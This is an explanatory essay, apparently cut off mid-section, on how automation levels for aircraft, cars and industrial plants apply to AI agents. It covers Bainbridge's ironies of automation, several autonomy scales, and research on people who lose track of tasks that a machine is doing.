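# Automation levels and the move from supervising to delegating: how far cars and aircraft are a guide to AI agents

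## What the comparisons with bicycles, cars and autopilots claim

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a database, a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks with several steps. People who build and study agents often explain them by comparing them to bicycles, cars, aeroplanes and aircraft autopilots. Each comparison carries assumptions about how much attention the machine needs from its user, what happens when it fails and who is responsible for the result. Researchers have tested such assumptions for decades on pilots, drivers and industrial plant operators.

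An analyst preparing a quarterly sales report with a spreadsheet pulls the figures from the accounts, decides how to treat refunds that straddle two quarters, draws the charts and writes the commentary. The analyst makes every choice, including any that turn out to be bad, and the spreadsheet does the arithmetic.

The same analyst can instead supervise an agent, which means following or approving its work while the agent is doing it, ready to step in. The agent proposes to query the accounts database and shows a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent carries it out. The analyst approves, then approves a merge of two tables, and perhaps notices at the fifth prompt that the agent is about to count the refunds twice.

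Or the analyst writes three sentences giving the goal, the format and an instruction to send nothing outside the finance team, goes to lunch, and comes back to twelve finished pages. This is delegating, which means setting a goal and limits, leaving the steps to the agent, and judging the result. Some companies already work this way. Ivan Zhao's December 2025 essay *Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds* describes more than 700 agents working alongside the 1,000 employees of Notion, the software company Zhao runs. The agents' jobs include writing weekly status reports.

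In a handover, control passes from machine to person, and either can initiate it. The agent may stop because two revenue totals disagree, or the analyst may stop the agent because of the refunds. The analyst with the spreadsheet never faces a handover because they never gave up control, but the analyst who delegated may have to take over an hour into the work without having seen any of the steps.

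### Effort and steering

The bicycle comparison comes from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. In a 1990 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Jobs recalled a magazine article that ranked species by the energy they use to travel. The condor came first and humans about a third of the way down, but a human on a bicycle beat the condor easily. Jobs said a computer had always been "a bicycle of the mind", a tool that amplifies abilities people already have. The idea was at least ten years old by then. Jobs had even tried to change the Macintosh's code name to "Bicycle", according to *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011).

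The article was *Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, 1973), which gives the figures but doesn't mention a condor. A walking human uses about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, and a cyclist about 0.15. This fivefold gain comes without an engine: the rider still supplies all the effort and does all the steering, but less of that effort is wasted. A spreadsheet fits this description well, and in the same interview Jobs named it as the program that set off the first boom in personal computers.

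In the car comparison, the machine supplies the effort and the person still steers. Zhao says AI agents have moved programmers from riding a bicycle to driving a car. His example is Notion's other co-founder, who runs three or four coding agents at once and queues up tasks before lunch or bed so that they work while the co-founder is away or asleep. By the definitions above, this is delegating, and "driving" understates how much the co-founder has handed to the machine. Zhao expects a later move "from driving to self-driving", once the information a job needs is in one place and people can check office work as readily as programmers test code.

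Going from a bicycle to a car replaces the rider's effort with an engine's, but the driver still watches the road, picks the lane and makes every small correction. If the engine dies, the driver is already steering and can guide the car to the verge. Going from driving to an autopilot shifts the moment-to-moment decisions to the machine, which steers while the person watches. Only this second move creates a handover problem, because when the autopilot fails, the person must suddenly take over decisions they were not making.

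A case from the Canadian Arctic shows the difference between the two. *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, by the science writer Tim Requarth, retells a study by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs of Inuit hunters in Igloolik. Snowmobiles had replaced dog sleds there and let hunters travel faster, but the hunters still had to find their way by wind and snowdrifts. Satellite navigation, which arrived in the mid-1990s, did the way-finding for them. During a search for a missing traveller in a blizzard, an elder realised that the device's route led straight towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, and took over. The handover went well because someone in the party could still find the way without the device.

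Requarth instead distinguishes tools that amplify a person's effort from tools that replace it, and on that basis attacks Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, for saying that ChatGPT had taken us "from the bicycle to the steam engine". Nadella has since partly returned to the bicycle comparison. The Hans India's *Satya Nadella* quotes his year-end message for 2025, which asks for a concept that "evolves" the bicycle and treats AI as scaffolding, not a substitute. But the snowmobile also replaced effort, and the elders adopted it without feeling that it threatened their knowledge. Satellite navigation takes over decisions more than effort, and it worried them because a traveller could now succeed while knowing almost nothing about the land.

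Effort and steering are harder to separate in office work than on a bicycle, where the legs pedal and the hands steer. In the quarterly report, adding up columns is effort and choosing the quarter for a disputed invoice is steering, but much of the work is both. Someone who reads two hundred customer comments to summarise them decides, while reading, which ones matter, so an agent that takes over the reading also takes over those decisions. Agents that supply only effort, as a car does, are therefore probably rare in knowledge work, and people who think they have one may have something closer to an autopilot.

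### What an aircraft autopilot does

They may also have the wrong idea of an autopilot. It does less than casual comparisons suggest, in which it flies the aeroplane while the crew relax. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how it works in *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009). The pilot selects a heading, say 270 degrees. The autopilot compares it with the current heading, works out which way to turn and how steeply to bank (usually 30 degrees at most), and moves the control surfaces. If it is coupled to a navigation system, it can follow a whole programmed route and fly the approach to a runway.

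The autopilot carries out an instruction whether or not it is sensible. In heading mode it does not follow the programmed route and holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot commands a faster climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. The FAA calls the pilot's part a "managerial role". The pilot specifies the goal, confirms that the right mode has engaged, verifies that the aircraft is following the intended track, and stays ready to fly by hand. Pilots must also avoid trying to "help" by pushing on the controls while the autopilot is engaged, because in some cases the autopilot has trimmed against them to its limit and the aircraft has crashed.

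A pilot gives an autopilot a heading to follow, but a user who asks an AI agent for a quarterly report leaves it to choose the sources, the order of work and much of what the report will say. The user has therefore delegated a wider range of decisions than any pilot passes to an autopilot. The user also has less to check the result against. A pilot can compare the heading selected with the heading flown, but no instrument shows whether a report is right. Zhao concedes that programmers can test code but nobody has an equivalent test for a strategy memo.

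An autopilot does a narrower job, but regulators still expect the crew to supervise it. In *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999, the FAA explains that it has traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload without relieving the crew of any responsibility for the flight path. It adds that at least one pilot should monitor the autopilot at all times.

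The FAA then gives reasons to doubt that pilots can always do this. Ice can build up on an aircraft so gradually that a crew not flying by hand never feels the controls lose their grip. The autopilot carries on until it has no control left to apply, and disengages. The crew suddenly hold an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and aerodynamically much worse than the one they last flew. In an incident that US investigators took up in 1991, an airliner in cruise had tipped into a steep bank before the crew noticed anything on their instruments, and it fell nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. An autopilot fault, the investigators found, can roll an aircraft too slowly for anyone to feel. (The best-known accident after an autopilot disconnected, Air France 447 in 2009, comes up later, under the taking back of control.)

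The FAA's remedy was an earlier alert. One commenter objected that alerts would make crews more dependent on the automation and less likely to keep watching. The FAA replied that it intended the alerts as an added safeguard for a vigilant crew, but it seemed to assume that crews would stay vigilant, which the commenter had doubted.

### Wang's aeroplane

The most recent comparison is with aeroplanes. Wang (2026), in *AI agents are ‘aeroplanes for the mind’*, an article in *Nature*, argues that agents speed people up even more than bicycles do but are harder to control, and that their mistakes can have huge consequences. In Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026), Dashun Wang, who teaches management at Northwestern University, explains that a bicycle crash does mostly local damage, while an aeroplane crash can be catastrophic for everyone on board and often for people on the ground.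 Wang's team had built SciSciGPT, a set of agents that runs statistical analyses and draws charts for researchers who study science itself, and that work led to the fear that "fast science without reflection risks converging on mistakes at scale."

How well the comparison fits depends on what the agent can affect. A wrong quarterly report is like a bicycle crash if the analyst reads it before anyone else does. Wang's aeroplane becomes a better comparison when the agent can publish, pay or send things by itself, or when thousands of people rely on the same agent and get the same error.

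Wang wants the researcher to be "pilot-in-command", with a crew of agents. In aviation, the pilot in command has final authority over the flight and final responsibility for it, whoever is at the controls. By this comparison, the researcher is responsible for the work, but may not notice an error in time or be able to do anything about it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted both in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In her account, designers see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job, essentially watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

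Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. The computer is there because it decides faster than the operator, using more information and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is hard to see why human judgement would be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

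Taking over is worse, for three reasons. First, skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Second, control comes back to the person when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation does. Third, the person doesn't know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

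Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. People develop their knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", but later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The paper's central paradox is that automation leaves the operator a job that only someone still controlling the process could do. Ironically, the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training.

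Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, and the paper contains no new experiment. It also has limits that people who apply it to AI tend to overlook. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge says, it should shut down automatically when something goes wrong. The harder case is something like an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep stable. The paper also ends by calling people "impressive problem solvers" when they have no time pressure. Much office work can be paused and isn't urgent. An agent halfway through a report can wait until Monday, though waiting won't help if it has already emailed the draft to investors.

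Uwe Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument directly to AI. It argues that the people now overseeing agents learned their trade by practising it, that their skill will decay as they do less of the work, and that their successors will never acquire it. Friedrichsen admits that the decay is not yet visible, and the evidence is mostly Friedrichsen's own rusty coding, so the argument is best read as a forecast. Zhao, by contrast, likens the "human in the loop" to the flag bearer whom a British law of 1865 required to walk ahead of every motor vehicle, and wants people to "supervise the loops from a leveraged point, not be in them". But a person who supervises from outside the loop is exactly the operator that Bainbridge described, and on Bainbridge's account the routine contact with the work, which Zhao counts as waste, keeps a supervisor competent.

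Which of them is right about agents is a matter for evidence, on three claims:

1. A person who watches a machine that is nearly always right will miss its rare errors. Does the analyst read the fortieth permission prompt as carefully as the first, and what does the analyst catch in twelve fluent pages that arrive already finished?
2. A person who has not been doing a task cannot take it over quickly and well. How long does the analyst need to make sense of the agent's half-done work, and does the deadline leave that long?
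3. A person who stops doing a task loses the skill to step in, and a newcomer never gains it. After two years of delegated reports, would the analyst still see that the refunds had gone in twice?

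## How scales of automation levels work and what they leave out

All three claims depend on how much of the job the person has handed over. The analyst who reads forty permission prompts has kept more of the work on the quarterly report than the analyst who goes to lunch, but "more" and "less" are imprecise when two arrangements differ in several ways at once. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to be more exact by giving machines a level of automation, a grade on a scale of ways to divide a task between person and machine.

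These scales measure different things, though people tend to treat them as rival versions of one measurement. The oldest one in common use grades who makes a decision. The one for cars depends heavily on who has to take over when the machine can't cope. The best-known one for AI agents grades how much the user still has to do. The same agent can rank high on one scale and in the middle of another, so "a Level 4 agent" means little until someone names the scale.

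### Ten ways to share a decision

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching their limits, remote arms were clumsier than divers, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do underwater repairs alone, which left arrangements in which a person and a computer shared control. In Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at MIT, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, run it by pressing a button, and pull on the control stick to take back control of the arm.

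Their table of arrangements ran to three pages. Most people who cite it use a shorter version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed 22 years later. Put simply, the ten levels are:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
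4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

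Suppose an agent working on the quarterly report finds that the same refunds appear in both quarters. At Level 4, it recommends removing them from the second quarter, and the analyst decides whether to do so. At Level 5, it removes them once the analyst clicks "approve". At Level 6, it announces that it will remove them at noon. At Level 7, it removes them and leaves a note.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the analyst is at lunch, the change waits at Level 5 but goes through at Level 6. A permission prompt that waits for an answer is Level 5. If it defaults to "yes" after sixty seconds, it is Level 6, even if it looks nearly identical on the screen.

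The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 are about how many options the person sees, 5 and 6 are about consent, and 7 to 9 are about what the person finds out afterwards. A system can rank differently on each. For example, an agent might give its user a minute to veto each action but keep no record of what it did, which would make it a 6 on consent and something like an 8 on what the user finds out afterwards.

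A bigger limitation is that the ten levels describe a single decision, and writing a quarterly report involves hundreds. They also start once there are options to choose between, so they leave out the work of finding out what is going on.

### Splitting the task into stages

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

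Suppose a company's customer service department uses two agents. One sorts two hundred complaints into themes, and a manager decides what to do about them. The other sends two hundred customers a letter that the manager has written. The first agent has a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information and a low level for the rest of the task. The second has a high level only for carrying out the action. Both might fall near the middle of a single scale, though they would go wrong in different ways. The manager still decides how to respond to the complaints, but knows them only through the first agent's themes, which could be misleading. With the second agent, the manager knows exactly what the letter says, but it could go to the wrong addresses.

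The stages fit agents less neatly than they fit a system such as a radar display. An agent looking for a programming error may change a line of code just to see what happens, which is both carrying out an action and gathering information. An agent can also go through all the stages dozens of times in a few minutes. The profile still helps identify what the person has kept, as long as nobody expects the stages to come in order.

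### Who has to save the car

J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The levels here follow the 2021 edition, on which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) modeled its own scale of agents. Driving is continuous and rarely offers a single decision to approve or veto, so the levels depend on whether a person or the system does each of three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it, and acting as the fallback, which means bringing the car to safety when the automation can't go on.

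The answers hold only inside the system's operating domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for, such as driving on motorways below a certain speed in dry weather.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
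| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

A system at a higher level doesn't necessarily drive better. A slow campus shuttle with no driver is Level 4, while a car that can cross a continent as its driver supervises is Level 2. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operating domain.

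Levels 2 and 3 are both partial automation, in which the machine does most of the task but relies on a person to catch its failures or take over. They can feel the same to the driver, since in both cases the car keeps to its lane and holds its distance. The difference is who must respond when, for example, a lorry ahead sheds its load. At Level 2, the driver has to see the load and brake. The car may well brake first, but the driver can't count on that, and the car need not warn the driver about what it has missed. At Level 3, the car has to detect the load. It also has to recognise when it is about to leave its operating domain, or when something has broken, and alert the person early enough to take over. Until it does, the person can read email but must stay awake.

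This is why the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters more than the others. At Level 2 the person is still driving, with a lot of help, while at Level 3 the machine drives and the person must be ready to take over when asked. Under the three claims at the end of the last section, a Level 2 driver has the problem of watching for rare errors, and a Level 3 user mostly trades it for the problem of taking over suddenly after not paying attention. The manufacturer's promise also changes at this line, which affects who pays after a crash.

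A car's automation level describes how its makers divided the duties between driver and system, so nobody can tell the level by watching the car drive well. A Level 2 system that has gone a year without a mistake is still Level 2 if its makers need the driver to watch. This is odd for a scale that people use to rank systems, but it makes the scale useful, because drivers need to know what they have to do when the car fails.

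### Scales for AI agents

Scales for AI agents keep the numbered levels of earlier scales but use them to measure something different. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without its user, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. In the paper's example, only the user's role changes between levels. Each time, the user asks the same agent, which has a web browser and can run code and write documents, to explain what generative AI has done to the US economy since 2022.

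At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites parts of it, and they divide the work, with the agent reading reports and the user analysing the data. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides it can skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part.

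At Level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve more attention. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take control or edit the document directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent picks the data sets and the method, and returns only when it needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. At Level 5 the user is an observer who can read an activity log and switch the agent off.

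The agent scale puts the handover to a person at a different level than the car scale does, so expectations carried over from cars would be wrong. Level 3 in a car depends on a person who can take the wheel. On the agent scale, the user can take over at Level 2 but may no longer be able to at Level 3, where they can only send messages.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice and doesn't simply follow from ability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended if all it does is arithmetic. The driving standard likewise doesn't treat a level as a measure of skill. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels is harder to reconcile with this view, because its result depends partly on capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and is rated Level 5 if it passes. If it fails, a standby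 user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent designed never to consult anyone, but too weak to succeed alone, would therefore be rated below Level 5 even though its user can do nothing except watch.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is closer to the one for cars, at least in numbering. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2, which is close to Level 2 for driving, the agent does a range of tasks, and the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control at any moment.

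The two scales differ from A.3 onward. At A.3 the agent does most of the work but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. This makes it more like a junior colleague than a Level 3 car, which doesn't ask the driver whether to overtake. At A.4 the agent does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it when those circumstances no longer hold. A Level 4 car has to get itself to safety at that point, but an A.4 agent still relies on a person, so the fallback test would put it at Level 3.

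Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy and three other properties: how complex a goal the agent can pursue, how general it is, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can change and in what kind of environment. An agent with modest powers over physical objects gets the same efficacy grade as one with larger powers that work only through people. The added properties are sensible, but the three environments (simulated, mediated by people, and physical) leave out much office software. For example, an agent that changes the prices on a live website is not in a simulation, handles no objects and needs no human intermediary.

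*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more specialised scale. Its five levels, AL0 to AL4, depend on whether the agent may carry out a task, break it into smaller ones, start new ones, and change who works with whom. They range from a passive tool, which may do none of these, to an "autonomous orchestrator", which may do all four.

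### One bug, six answers

Customers of an online shop complain that a discount code takes the discount off twice. A programmer asks an agent to find the error, fix it and deploy the fix (put the corrected version on the live site). The agent reads the error logs, finds the faulty line, changes it and runs the tests while the programmer does something else. Then it shows one prompt asking for permission to deploy. The programmer clicks "yes", though nobody has decided what should happen if the new version starts refusing orders.

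| Scale | Fixing the bug | Deploying the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 7: the agent acts, then reports | 5: the agent acts on approval |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, a level per stage | High at all four stages | High, except for choosing the action, which needs approval |
| SAE J3016 by analogy, 0 to 5 | About 3: the programmer is on call | 2, 3 or 4, depending on who watches the live site and who restores the old version |
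| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4: approver | 4: approver |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | A.3: independent except for critical decisions | A.3 |
| Hasan and colleagues, AL0 to AL4 | AL3: the agent breaks down the work itself | AL3 by its definition, AL2 by its match with Sheridan and Verplank |

Some of the disagreement is just numbering, but the last row also involves an inconsistency. Hasan and colleagues define AL3 as leaving critical decisions to human approval, which describes the deployment exactly. However, they match AL3 with levels 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale, where the computer no longer waits for approval, and put level 5 under AL2.

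The scales disagree in more interesting ways when one detail of the story changes. Suppose the programmer switches off the prompt, so that the agent deploys by itself and leaves a note. The deployment moves from 5 to 7 on the 1978 scale and from A.3 to about A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. It may not move on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an agent that comes back only for a missing password is still at Level 4. The driving level stays the same too, because the same people still watch the site and have to rescue it.

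A different change keeps the prompt but has the agent watch the live site for an hour after deploying and restore the old version by itself if orders start to fail. Under the driving tests, the deployment becomes Level 4, at least for failures of that kind. Its ratings on the other scales stay the same. Yet the shop would probably care much more about whether the agent reverses a bad release than about whether someone clicked "yes" beforehand.

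Someone who knows the car levels could therefore make the dangerous mistake of assuming that a Level 4 agent can be left unattended. A Level 4 car needs no person on standby, but on the scale with five user roles, the user of a Level 4 agent has to be available to give approvals and get it unstuck.

### The missing domain and the missing fallback

Much of the practical value of the driving levels comes from specifying the conditions under which the system can drive and who has to act when those conditions stop holding. Agent scales mostly leave out both. A driver learns little from "Level 3" alone, but with "Level 3 on motorways, below a certain speed, in dry weather", the driver knows when it is safe to look away and a regulator has something to test.

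A comparable statement for the shop's agent might be: "The agent may deploy changes to the catalogue and discount pages if the tests cover them, but only on weekdays when a programmer is on call. If orders fail, it restores the previous version and then calls the programmer." This would be more useful to the shop than any of the grades in the table.

It would also be harder to apply than it looks. A car can measure its speed and look up its position on a map, but an agent has to judge whether a bug belongs to the discount pages or to the payment system. That is hard here because a discount applied twice changes what the customer pays. The agent may be halfway through the work before it finds out which side of the boundary it is on. The fallback is also limited, since restoring the old version stops new errors but doesn't undo two thousand wrong invoices already sent. Bainbridge drew the same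 distinction between processes that can simply be shut down and ones that somebody has to keep running.

Feng and colleagues come closest to an operating domain with their proposal for "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government institute, non-profit or company, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. Each certificate would apply only to one combination of model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after, for example, giving the agent a tool for changing databases or moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

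So the permission would have limits, as a car's does. But a Level 3 car has to detect during the journey that it is reaching its limits, and respond. Nothing in the proposal would make an agent stop when its certificate lapsed. The off switch at Level 5 isn't a fallback either, because it works only if the observer notices the trouble, and switching off an agent halfway through a deployment may leave the site in a worse state than letting it finish. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 mentions "certain circumstances" and gives the principal a role outside them, which outlines a domain and a fallback but leaves the details unspecified.

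### Changing level within a minute

An agent may not stay at one level for long, even if the level is well defined. At 2.14 the shop's agent is reading logs and will describe what it has read only if the programmer asks, which is level 8 on the 1978 scale. At 2.15 it finds two possible repairs and asks which to use, which is level 3. The programmer picks one, and the agent writes it and reports back, which is level 7. The agent then asks for approval to deploy the repair, which is level 5.

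Hasan and colleagues define autonomy as a function of the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent gets a different level when any of these changes. For example, a rule that requires human approval before deployment lowers the agent's authority for that task but not for others.

Cars change level too. J3016 grades the feature in use, so a car might be at 0 in a side street, at 2 on the motorway and at 3 in a traffic jam. But the driver usually switches the feature on, and a dashboard light shows that it is active. With an agent, the only sign may be that a prompt doesn't appear. There is some evidence that users lose track of the level. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. The same participants hesitated to give the agent instructions because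 they couldn't tell how far it would go, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling". A label on the agent wouldn't have helped these people much unless it changed with the work.

### The case against levels

Military planners had the same difficulty with drones. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the co-chairs of a task force advising the US Department of Defense (DoD) said they had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them "counter-productive". Their main complaint was that the armed forces were using too little automation.

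They objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. They also thought levels give the false impression that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a class of vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission.

The Board's own list of proven but underused abilities shows the problem with that last idea. It includes automatic take-off and landing, flying between set points, and returning to base when the radio link fails. A drone could do all of these while a person on the ground studies its camera pictures and decides where it should go next. This drone lands itself but doesn't choose its own destination, and an average of the two levels would describe neither function. Its most important feature may be the return to base, which is a fallback, and a scale of decisions like the 1978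 one has no entry for it.

The task force wanted designers to write down which mental tasks the person does and which the computer does, for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved, and to show the trade-offs. For the shop, that would mean a short table showing who reads the logs, who chooses the repair, who approves the release, and who watches the site that evening. Writing the table is more work than picking a level from a scale, but a programmer could act on it.

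Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), agreed with the Board and added other objections. One is that the levels aren't reliably in order, because "autonomy" covers both how well a machine can manage without help and how far people allow it to. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal for themselves, but a large team of engineers directed them in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. The rovers had more competence than freedom. A single number can't distinguish this from the reverse combination, which is the dangerous one. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels give designers too little guidance and encourage people to see work as a sequence when much of it happens at once.

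These criticisms apply to some of the newer scales more than others. Feng and colleagues don't look only at the computer, since their levels all describe the user, and they separate what an agent can do from what its developers let it do. Their certificates set a maximum level, so an agent can still work at lower levels some of the time. J3016 avoids more of the criticisms because it grades features and specifies the fallback. The criticisms apply more to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, because each one describes what "the AI system can" do and a single grade covers the whole agent.

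### What a common language is worth

Sheridan and Verplank never offered their table as a design procedure, and the Board blamed some of the trouble on people who had misread it. The later model was more ambitious. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and colleagues promised "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Sheridan has since become less confident. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes commentaries from a journal issue on the subject. In one, Sheridan doubts that dividing work between people and machines can ever be a science, and expects the design of large systems to stay "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error." Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, add that such models have been of little use in predicting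 how people perform.

The remaining, more modest defence of levels is that they help people talk to each other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that without some grading, a regulator would have to apply the same rules to a program that follows a fixed script and to an agent that acts independently, and would be too strict with one or too lax with the other. The field could also use a shared vocabulary. Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition even of "agent", with OpenAI stressing that agents do tasks independently and Anthropic stressing that the language model directs its own process.

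For cars, automation levels mostly work as a shared vocabulary. An engineer, an insurer and a transport ministry can all use "Level 3" to mean that the car monitors the road and a person must take over when prompted. For AI agents, an engineer and an insurer might both say "Level 4" but be referring to different scales.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts a company's agents into three tiers of risk. It uses each agent's level on the scale of user roles, along with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve other factors, including what the agent has authority to do, how many systems it can reach, how widely a failure would spread and whether anyone can undo it. A 3 on any factor puts the agent in the top tier, and so does Level 5, whatever the scores. Levels 3 and 4 can only raise a borderline case from low to medium.

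The shop's agent scores a 3 for how widely a failure would spread, because the site is open to the public. That score would put it in the top tier whether the programmer was an approver or a collaborator who checked every line.

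## What people gain and lose as automation does more

The shop's programmer saves most of an afternoon by letting the agent find a bug, fix it and test the fix alone. If the fix is wrong, the programmer has to repair code they didn't write, without having worked through the problem themselves. Psychologists who study automation call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Giving a machine more of the work improves results while it functions but makes its failures more damaging.

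Hardly anyone disputes that automation improves ordinary work, since few companies would keep a machine that made it worse. The loss is harder to establish, because to measure it researchers have to make the machine fail on purpose and see how people cope.

### Losing track of the task

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying rules. In one condition, people made every decision themselves. In the other four, the expert system suggested decisions, made them with the person's consent, made them unless the person vetoed them, or made them alone. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide without it.

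Slow decisions after the failure went together with low situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Those in the middle conditions lost less than those whom the program had left with nothing to do. Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they have lost situation awareness because a machine was doing the task.

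Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has ridden to a friend's house a dozen times as a passenger may be unable to drive there, even though they saw every turn. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because changing the division of work changes several things at once. People may stop paying attention (see the next section), or they may have less information to see. An analyst who merges two tables by hand may notice that the number of rows has jumped by three hundred, but can't notice this if an agent reports only "tables merged". Losing skill can also slow people down, but that takes much longer than losing track of one task.

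In a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley illustrates one such loss with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted a late change of runway and meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their map identified it as R, so they typed "R" into the flight computer. But in the computer's database, R was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards Cali, still descending, and hit a mountain.

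The crew knew their altitude throughout. They took minutes to understand where the aircraft was going, and Endsley found no indication that they realised how close the ground was. The computer had flown exactly the route they entered and drawn it clearly on the display, but the display didn't show the terrain. However, accident reports are weaker evidence than experiments. In the same talk, Endsley counts poor situation awareness as a major cause in 88% of airline accidents involving human error between 1989 and 1992, but an investigator who already knows how a flight ended can easily find something its crew should have known.

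Later experiments showed a more complicated pattern. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before they reached its centre. There were always too many to clear, so the students needed a strategy. The computer helped at one of ten levels of automation, and in some trials the students had to take over the whole job three times, for a minute each time.

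More help from the computer was not always better, even while the computer was working. The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the targets and the computer did the clearing, and with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. In the talk, Endsley also described research with the same ten levels in which people were slowest to recover when the system had let them queue up tasks in advance. Notion's co-founder works in much the same way, queuing up work for coding agents before lunch.

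### Pooling eighteen experiments

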